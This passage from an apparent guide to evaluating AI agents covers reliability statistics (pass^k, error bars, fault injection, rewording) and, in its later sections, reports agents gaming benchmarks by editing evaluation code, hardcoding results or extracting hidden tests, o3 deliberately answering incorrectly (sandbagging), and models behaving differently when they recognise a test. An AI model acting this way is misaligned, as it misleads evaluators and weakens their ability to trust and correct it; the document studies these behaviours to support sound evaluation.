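Reclassifying run B halves pass^2 but barely changes pass@2. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. An evaluator who reports a pass^2 of 0.6 for the refund agent therefore needs to say that skipping the identity check didn't count as a failure.

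Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, close to the 0.6 in the table, but this shortcut slightly overestimates pass^2 on average. If the true success rate is 0.8, the true pass^2 is 0.64. Squaring the rates from many samples of five runs would give an average of 0.67, because lucky samples raise the square more than unlucky ones lower it. The formula above averages exactly 0.64. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out the same property for pass@k.

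Estimates that are correct on average can still be imprecise individually. For that agent, estimates of pass^2 from five runs have a standard deviation of 0.29, so a result of 0.3 or 1.0 on one task would not be unusual.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent. pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful run and discard the others without harm. A developer with good tests can do this, but a shop can't try a refund five times on a real customer and keep the best attempt. A large gap between pass@k and the ordinary success rate does show that the agent can solve some tasks that it doesn't solve consistently, but the gap doesn't predict how well the agent would perform after more training.

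The two measures can rank agents differently. In the Claw-Eval results of Ye and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass@3, each passing 82.9 percent of 199 tasks at least once in three runs. But Sonnet passed 67.8 percent of the tasks all three times, while Gemini passed 57.8 percent, a difference of 20 tasks.

### Why the average success rate misleads

Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of runs, so the probability that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. This calculation is correct for a single task or for tasks with the same success rate, but wrong for most benchmarks because, as Anthropic also notes, each task has its own rate.

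Suppose a test has two tasks, and the agent passes the first in every run and the second in half its runs. Its average success rate is 0.75. Its pass^3, the probability of passing all three of three runs, is 1 on the first task and 0.5³, or 0.125, on the second. The average pass^3 is therefore 0.56, well above the 0.42 obtained by cubing the average success rate.

The shortcut always underestimates pass^k when success rates differ between tasks, and the error grows with k. For k = 10 in the same example, 0.75¹⁰ is about 0.06, while the true pass^10 is 0.50 because the agent never fails the first task. The shortcut also overestimates pass@k, giving a pass@3 of 0.98 instead of 0.94.

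Estimating repeated-run reliability from the average success rate can produce a very large error on a real benchmark. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 percent of runs on τ-bench's retail tasks. If every task had that success rate, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task (pass^8) would be about 2 percent. Yao and colleagues measured about 25 percent. GPT-4o was therefore quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others. This is more useful to a developer than uniform unreliability, because they can find the weak tasks and work on them.

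### Error bars

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks an agent could face, and each run is a sample of what the agent might do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates these two sources of chance and recommends printing a standard error beside every score. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For T independent tasks with K runs each, it is:

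`standard error = √[(task variance + run variance / K) / T]`

Task variance measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks. Run variance measures how much results differ between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. More runs per task reduce only the run variance's contribution to the overall uncertainty.

The effect is easy to see if half of the tasks have a success rate of 1 and half have a rate of 0.5, as in the earlier example:

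| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 6.1 points |
| 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 250 | 4.2 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 250 tasks, 1 run each | 250 | 2.7 points |

Repeated runs of one task aren't independent evidence about other tasks, so an evaluator who ran 50 tasks five times each and treated the 250 runs as independent would report an error of 2.7 points when the real one is 4.2. A thousand runs of the refund task would measure the agent's success on that refund very precisely but reveal almost nothing about exchanges or orders that don't qualify for a refund.

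Tasks can also resemble one another. If ten tasks use the same customer record or policy clause, an agent that misreads it may fail all ten. Clustered standard errors account for the similarity within each group of related tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that clustered errors on popular tests could be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent tasks. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench probably need this correction because their designers built them by combining a small set of faults.

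A comparison between two agents can be more precise than either agent's score. If both attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task, which largely cancels differences in difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two models and to clustered questions.

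Variation between runs can be enough on its own to make an agent appear to have improved when it hasn't. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word.

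If two equally good agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their single-run scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a reported gain of two or three points could easily be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task and a power analysis, which calculates how many runs are needed to detect an improvement of a given size. With the same standard deviation, an evaluator would need about nine benchmark runs per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of two points at the usual 5 percent significance level. A gain detected this way would hold for those 500 tasks, but not necessarily for other code.

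The same caution applies to pass^k. Claude Opus 4.6 led Claw-Eval with a pass^3 of 70.4 percent, against 67.8 percent for Sonnet, a difference of only five tasks. Pan and colleagues add that rankings can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty, the software and the judge. An agent may appear better overall when it is better only on the kind of task in the benchmark.

### Twelve measures of reliability

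A success rate also leaves out how an agent's behaviour varies and whether anyone can predict its failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
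|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between runs, as a share of the longer run |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
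| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded requests / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Probability that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
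| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

The outcome formula compares the variation between runs with the maximum possible for a pass-or-fail result. It gives 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when all runs have the same result. For the refund runs scored by outcome, the success rate p is 0.8 and consistency is 0.36. If run B counts as a failure, p falls to 0.6 and consistency to 0.04.

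Runs A and E show how the two trajectory metrics differ. The agent made the same four calls in both runs, but with the first two swapped. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. The order of actions is scored by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The swap takes two substitutions in a sequence of four, so the order scores 0.5.

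Calibration also differs from discrimination, which measures whether confidence is higher for successful runs than for failed ones. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence after every run and succeeds in 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the shop decide which refunds a person should check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues average the metrics as follows:

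`consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resources) / 3`

`robustness = (faults + environment + prompts) / 3`

`reliability = (consistency + robustness + Brier score) / 3`

Trajectory is the average of the two trajectory metrics, so that they don't count twice as much as the outcome.

### How fifteen models performed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors.

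Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and changing server load. In further runs, the team reworded the requests, injected tool faults, or changed the format of the data. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged violations and their severity.

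Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The results may differ because τ-bench has a fixed set of tools and a closed database, while a GAIA question can lead an agent to any page on the web.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but vary the order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they had more ways to approach a task. Costs were also unpredictable, especially on GAIA's harder questions, where many Claude models and the Gemini models took far more actions.

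Recent models were better calibrated, with Claude models generally the best, but discrimination improved on τ-bench and stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, every agent was overconfident, and for most, a high confidence rating was a poor indicator of whether the run had succeeded. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their own failures. An agent's stated confidence would therefore be a weak basis for an airline to decide which bookings to review.

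Some earlier findings of overconfidence came from faulty tests. If an agent confidently gives the right answer but the answer key is wrong, the metric records a confident failure. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, accuracy and predictability rose for nearly all agents, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably rise.

The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

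The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and each of the 26 airline tasks accounts for 3.8 points of accuracy. Small differences between models on τ-bench therefore deserve little weight. The broader finding that accuracy and consistency can change independently is better supported, because it follows partly from how the metrics work.

### Consistent failure and harmless variation

An agent that fails every run of every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they want to measure reliability separately from ability. The distinction has some practical value. If an agent always fails at exchanges and always succeeds at refunds, a shop can send exchanges to a person, but it can't divide the work this way if the agent fails at both unpredictably.

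However, the metric can fall when an agent improves. An agent that succeeds in 10 percent of a task's runs has a consistency of 0.64. If a better model raises its success rate to 50 percent, consistency falls to 0, and the agent has to reach 90 percent before it regains its original score. Some of the gap between rising accuracy and flat reliability could come from tasks that agents used to fail every time and now sometimes pass. pass^k doesn't have this problem because it rises whenever the success rate rises. Evaluators should report pass^k alongside consistency.

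Using only five runs also makes an erratic agent look slightly steadier than it is. If the true success rate is 0.5, true consistency is 0, but the formula gives an average of 0.2 over many samples of five runs. The bias shrinks with more runs.

The robustness ratios have a similar weakness. An agent whose accuracy is 10 percent with or without faults scores 1, while one that drops from 90 to 80 percent under faults scores 0.89, even though the second agent is far more useful in both conditions.

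Safety has its own formula:

`safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)`

The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often violations occur and their average severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the reliability average because the worst violations are rare and, as with gated scores, averaging would hide them. The formula can hide them too. An agent that causes the most severe harm in 1 percent of tasks and otherwise follows every rule scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a violation of the lowest severity in 4 percent of tasks.

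Varied trajectories are often harmless. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that tries different routes may cope better with obstacles, and that variety is the purpose of a brainstorming tool. They allow evaluators to leave trajectory consistency out of the average. For the shop, the difference between runs A and E doesn't matter, because in both the agent verifies the customer before paying. The difference between runs A and B does matter, even though every call in run B also appears in run A.

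If every route obeys the rules, reaches the right outcome and stays within budget, the shop can reasonably ignore the differences between them, unless an auditor has to follow each case through a fixed procedure. A low trajectory score is then a reason to read some runs, but it isn't a failure in itself.

### Making tools fail

Fault injection means deliberately making tool calls fail or slow down during a run. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes a fault, such as a misconfigured server, from the failure the agent encounters, such as an error message. Evaluators can imitate the failure at the point where the agent's call reaches the server, which gives them more control than breaking the server. Failures include timing failures, in which the reply arrives late or never, and content failures, in which the reply is wrong or unusable.

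Ye and colleagues tested three models on Claw-Eval's 161 general tasks with fault rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At a rate of 0.6, each call to a mock service independently had a 60 percent chance of a fault. Of these faults, 35 percent were rate-limit errors, 35 percent were server errors, and 30 percent were delays of two to four seconds. So at the 0.6 rate, about 42 percent of the agent's calls returned an error message.

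As the fault rate rose from 0 to 0.6, pass@3 stayed nearly flat, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with pass^3 falling from 70.8 to 56.5 percent and pass@3 from about 81 to 77 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher average score than GLM-5-Turbo without faults but lost nearly twice as much, so that score was a poor guide to which of the two would cope better.

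Ye and colleagues conclude that faults mainly reduce consistency and leave the agents' best performance intact. This pattern is partly arithmetic. If faults lower an agent's success rate on a task from 95 to 80 percent, its pass@3 falls only from 99.99 to 99.2 percent, but its pass^3 falls from 86 to 51 percent. Any disturbance that makes an agent somewhat less successful on tasks it usually passes will produce the same pattern. pass^3 is still the better warning for the shop, since the drop would barely show in pass@3.

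The scoring may also have increased the drop. A fifth of each run's score depends on recovering the failing tools, and a run passes at 0.75. A safe run that completes 80 percent of the task scores 0.84 when there are no faults, but scores 0.74 and fails if the agent recovers only half of the failing tools. Some of the lost passes could therefore be runs in which the agent completed just as much of the task. An evaluator would need to compare completion scores too to measure how the faults affected task completion.

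Rabanser and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Most of their agents scored close to 1 for fault robustness on τ-bench and high on GAIA, even with a fault rate of 0.2. But in their published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Only 10.5 percent of faults would remain after all three retries, so an agent would see an error in about 2 percent of its calls and would have about a 19 percent chance of seeing at least one in a ten-call task. If the experiment followed that code, the high scores reflect the combined performance of the agent and the retry software, and are weak evidence of how the agent handles frequent errors.

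Fault rates are also hard to compare between tasks. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate to each step, so longer tasks are more likely to include a fault. At a rate of 0.2, the chance of at least one fault is 59 percent for a four-call refund and 89 percent for a ten-call task. A steep decline in performance on long tasks may only mean that they contained more faults. The paper uses the same random seeds for every method it compares, so that no method gets an easier series of faults than another.

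Some planned faults never happen because the agent doesn't call the affected tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts occurred in 99 percent of the runs meant to have them, but missing tools occurred in only 71 percent. The analysis excludes the runs without a fault and keeps 1,694 of 1,920. Counting the excluded runs as recoveries would have made the agents look too robust. But excluding them can introduce a different bias, because a run in which the agent chose the wrong tool or gave up early could avoid the fault and be dropped from the comparison.

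Three of the four faults in that study give the agent an error message. The fourth corrupts the result without warning, so the agent has to notice the problem itself. The study of self-healing systems tests a similar case by replacing a correct result with a plausible but false one. These tests matter for the shop because an agent that handles every timeout well could still refund the wrong amount if `get_order` returned another customer's total. The errors and delays in Claw-Eval don't test for this.

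A fault in a call that changes data also needs careful design. If `issue_refund` fails before the payment, the agent should try again. If the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, trying again pays the customer twice. The shop should test both cases and check that the order ends with exactly one refund. A measure based only on successful tool replies would reward the agent for the second payment.

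Independent faults are also easier to recover from than many real outages. When a payment service goes down for ten minutes, an immediate retry will fail too, and so will every other customer's refund request during that time. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components without evidence that they fail independently. Pass^k calls for the same caution, because it can overstate or understate the chance of several successes in a row if a shared cause makes several runs fail together.

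### Rewording the request

Customers ask for the same thing in different words, so evaluators also test whether an agent's success depends on the wording. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of every request in the style of a real user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, they also told the simulated customer to keep that style for the rest of the conversation.

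Rewording revealed clearer differences between the models than tool faults did. It reduced most of the leading models' accuracy only slightly on τ-bench, but reduced several models' accuracy a lot on GAIA. An agent that slightly misreads an airline request still has only a few functions to choose from, and the customer can correct it. On the web, the same misreading can lead to a wrong search and several more steps based on that search.

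The test is fair only if each reworded version asks for the same thing as the original, and some of the published examples don't quite do so. One GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps of reasoning. In a booking request, three checked bags become "a few bags with me", three in total, which leaves out that the customer wants to check them. The software filter removed very short versions but wouldn't catch changes like these. An evaluator should have a person compare each version with the original before attributing a lower score to the agent.

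The team also changed the format of the data without changing its meaning. For example, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the field `flight_number` became `flightNumber`. Most agents handled these changes well. The test didn't cover larger changes that a deployed agent might meet, such as a new version of a service or a reorganised database.

Testing each disturbance separately can miss failures that occur only in combination. An agent might understand an informal request and recover from a timeout, yet lose track of the request when both happen. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore combines three levels of rewording with two fault rates and runs each agent twice on every combination, for a total of 12 runs per task. Its highest level of rewording adds distracting details and corrections partway through the task. These additions are realistic, but they can make the task itself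 harder, so a lower score at that level doesn't necessarily mean the agent is sensitive to phrasing.

The grid has 20 tasks, so each combination contains only 40 runs per agent. Even if those runs were independent, a success rate of 80 percent would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Such a test could detect a large drop in an agent's success rate under two simultaneous disturbances, but it would need many more tasks to detect a modest one.

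## Agents that exploit the test or recognise it

Repeated runs and error bars make a score more precise, but they can't show whether the agent passed by doing the task. An agent can pass by exploiting the test, or it can recognise the test and behave better than it would with a real customer. Both problems can leave the score looking normal, so evaluators have to look for them in the trajectories.

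### Passing without doing the task

When an agent exploits the test, researchers call it reward hacking or cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines it as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work.

The simplest way for an agent to cheat is to find the answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that found the solutions to hacking challenges in blog posts or copied a fix from a project's history. An agent can also pass the check without doing the task, for instance by writing the expected results into its program instead of calculating them. Or it can exploit a fault in the environment, as some agents did by changing the evaluation code to report success. In the shop's sandbox, an agent that could edit the database directly might add a refund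 record without calling `issue_refund`. The stored data would then match the goal state, but the customer would have received no money.

Agents could get an undeserved pass by accident from the faulty graders in CVE-Bench and KernelBench. Cheating, by contrast, involves an action aimed at the score, so an evaluator has to establish the action's purpose. *OWE-Bench* counts an attempt only if the agent carried out the action and the commands show what it was for. The agent's written reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, because models differ widely in how much of it they reveal. An attempt counts even if the agent later reversed it or the software blocked it. The auditors left out eleven borderline cases, including one in which an agent used an edited copy of a checker to run measurements during development.

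Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that copied an existing fix for a bug may be unable to fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Their argument is a reply to people who see a working shortcut as a sign of ability, since a developer might be glad if an agent found an existing fix.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length means the time a skilled person needs, and the agent may be much faster or slower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

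In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

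METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. To see how much the choice can matter, suppose an agent attempts tasks of a certain length ten times. It passes four times honestly, fails three times without cheating and passes three times by cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
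| Drop | 4 of 7, or 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An outcome grader would record seven passes in the example, and an evaluator would need the agent's commands to identify the three dishonest ones. If METR had kept only the scores, its only figure would have been the highest one, equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

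METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a figure of 11.3 hours. This rule treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have completed honestly. The figure also depends on how well METR detects cheating. A missed case stays in the data as a pass and a false alarm turns a real pass into a failure, so the true value could be higher or lower.

Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a result far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the upper end of the estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. Dropping them may also bias the result, since a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would mostly lose runs on the tasks it finds hardest.

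METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Those scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation, whose communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says their review didn't change any of its conclusions.

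### What the logs contain

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Princeton, evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. The researchers searched 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find behaviour described in a rubric. The rubrics covered shortcuts, violations of instructions, failed tool calls, attempts to check results, recovery from errors, and obstacles in the environment.

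On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. On two scientific computing benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

The logs also showed that some scores were too low. Agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, they broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60 percent of failed tasks. A scaffold supplied with τ-bench included real test tasks among the worked examples it gave the agent, which invalidated a whole set of results. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after they had paid for the runs.

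The team checked Docent only on a sample of the transcripts it had flagged, so the eight looked-up answers are a minimum.

Kirgis and colleagues later examined the τ-bench airline runs of 13 models. They judged half of the tasks faulty, and excluding those tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. This implies an average of about 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks. The team had looked for faults partly by searching for tasks that almost every agent failed, so excluding them was bound to raise the score. The case for excluding them depends on the team's manual check of each task.

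In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. A model judge searched the same logs for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old, but a shop choosing between newer agents could use the same check.

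### How often agents cheat

Audits published in 2026 found very different rates of exploitation. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 20 software projects, each of which would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. A review of all 1,300 runs, aided by a model judge, found attempts to exploit the environment or the grader in about 180 of them (13.8 percent). *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 trajectories (69 percent). *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that the developers of a smaller model audited 4,352 trajectories and confirmed four cases, all from repeated attempts at the same task.

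These figures can't be combined into a general rate because the audits covered different models and tasks, used different definitions, and selected trajectories differently. The developers of Occamy-1.0 infer from the concentration of cheating in a single task that faults in the test caused it, not strategic deception by the model. The concentration supports the first claim, but a faulty task only provides an opportunity to cheat, and different models may respond to it differently.

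An attempt to exploit the test also doesn't always raise the score. *SWE-Marathon* gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marked the first action that looked like an exploit, such as probing the grader, and 0.85 or more meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. The team counted an exploit as successful only if the run reached 0.85 and also passed. Since no combination passed more than 30 percent of its runs, many attempts may not have raised the score.

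Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting cheating separately among passed and failed runs. If nearly all of it occurs in failed runs, it does not inflate the benchmark score much, although the agent's conduct may still worry a developer. Ordinary logs may not be enough to tell whether cheating affected the score. *BenchShield* reports that almost none of the attempts could be connected to the final score using the benchmarks' own records, so evaluators also need to record what happens inside the grader.

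Cheating is hard to find in the logs because a cheating run can consist almost entirely of honest work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) assembled 169 trajectories that contain reward hacking to test how well monitors find it. The median trajectory had 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one cheating command. The researchers inserted the cheating into 128 of them, so a monitor's success on this set may not carry over to cheating that agents devise themselves.

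### Defences

Evaluators can remove many opportunities for agents to exploit a test before testing begins. Desai and colleagues cite a finding that over 15 percent of tasks in five major benchmarks of command-line work have graders that an agent could exploit. For their own benchmark, they had an adversarial agent search each task for ways to pass without doing the work, then repaired and retested any task where it succeeded.

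They also hid the stricter tests that decide the score. An agent working for hours needs some feedback, as an engineer would, so most tasks include visible tests that it can run freely. Some tasks also combine different kinds of check, since a trick that satisfies one is less likely to satisfy them all. When the agent has to build a copy of a web application, code checks the application's functions, a second agent uses the finished program through its screen, and the run receives the lower of the two scores.

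A fresh environment removes leftovers from earlier runs, but the starting image can also contain answers. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, found that agents could cheat on all four of its agent benchmarks by looking in the project history or searching the web for the solution. The models' developers removed the leaked history from the images, then ran a model judge over every run and reviewed the results by hand. They found no significant cheating.

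Blocking the internet also prevents an agent from looking up answers. But only six of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* run offline, so the evaluators still have to check the trajectories for copied solutions.

The shop can protect its refund test by checking actions as well as results. For every refund in the database, code can look for a matching `issue_refund` call in the payment service's log. An agent that added the record directly would then fail.

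Telling agents not to cheat helps to some extent. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch*, agents rarely cheated when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. But Desai and colleagues warn that such instructions stop working reliably when agents have hours to complete a task. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so evaluators should publish that wording alongside any cheating rate.

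*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat and uses code, rather than a judge, to detect when an agent takes one. This reliably counts how often agents take the planted opportunities, but it can't reveal cheating methods that the designers didn't anticipate.

People still need to read some of the runs. For *OWE-Bench*, model reviewers read every run, and auditors checked each counted finding by hand against the commands, instructions and grader. People also need to read a random sample of the unflagged runs, as with other model judges. If they read 100 and find no cheating, the true rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 3 percent, since at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain no cheating. Runs that scored unusually well for very little work are worth checking separately.

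Log analysis is expensive and relies on fallible model judges. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task, and that spending money on close reading of a few logs is more valuable than spending it on extra runs. This is plausible for a benchmark that nobody has audited. If readers have already found and fixed the benchmark's main faults, the money might be better spent on more tasks.

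Missing an exploit does more harm when developers reuse the runs for training. *Occamy-1.0* warns that selecting training examples by score alone may reward an isolated exploit and teach the agent to repeat it.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks evaluators are watching, or badly because it thinks simulated actions have no consequences. The second explanation could apply to Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

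Recognising a test can also lead an agent to score below its ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score on physics questions would be penalised and that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

The most common way to measure test awareness is to have a model judge read the agent's written reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7. A 5 means the model recognises a test with reasonable confidence. A 7 means this recognition is central to the model's reasoning and clearly shapes what it does, and the model also considers the test's purpose. Evaluators have to adapt such a scale for agents, because coding agents often work in sandboxes in ordinary use and may mention one without suspecting a test.

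In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested about 13 percent of the time in Anthropic's tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Four recent models voiced suspicion of a test in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, and two older ones did so in 29 and 36 percent, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The 2025 figure comes from different scenarios, so the rise from 13 percent doesn't measure how fast awareness is growing.

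The recent models also misbehaved far less often than the older ones, but Anthropic's researchers don't know whether suspicion or training caused the difference. Comparing runs with and without voiced suspicion wouldn't settle this, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, such as how tempting or artificial they are.

A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so researchers look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished evaluation from deployment in at least some layers. This shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the models' behaviour.

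To test whether recognising a test changes Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested significantly less often, and in some cases its misaligned behaviour increased. Transformer reports that it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness seems to explain only part of the improvement over them. This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between models because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, although suppressing the features may have had other effects too.

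Outside evaluators have treated a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to doubt good results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs expressed this awareness too often. In a February review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that such awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught.

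More realistic tests are a partial answer. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. The company acknowledges that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A drop in voiced suspicion could therefore mean that the tests are more convincing or that the models write about their suspicions less.

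If a shop's agent breaks no rule in 1,000 independent refund runs, its true violation rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3 percent. If the agent voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 600 of those runs, the other 400 support a limit of only about 0.75 percent, and even that assumes it had no unvoiced suspicions. If it recognised every run as a test, the results would set no limit on its violation rate when it believes the customer is real.

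METR is similarly cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned extensively about its test environment. METR finds the model's overt cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI detected and reported such behaviour, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR might be more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to evade detection. According to METR, ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release.

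## From test results to a release decision

The shop eventually has to decide whether to let its agent pay real refunds. Test results can support that decision only if the shop chose its tasks well, set its pass marks in advance, and knows how well sandbox results predict the agent's behavior with real customers.

### Building the test suites

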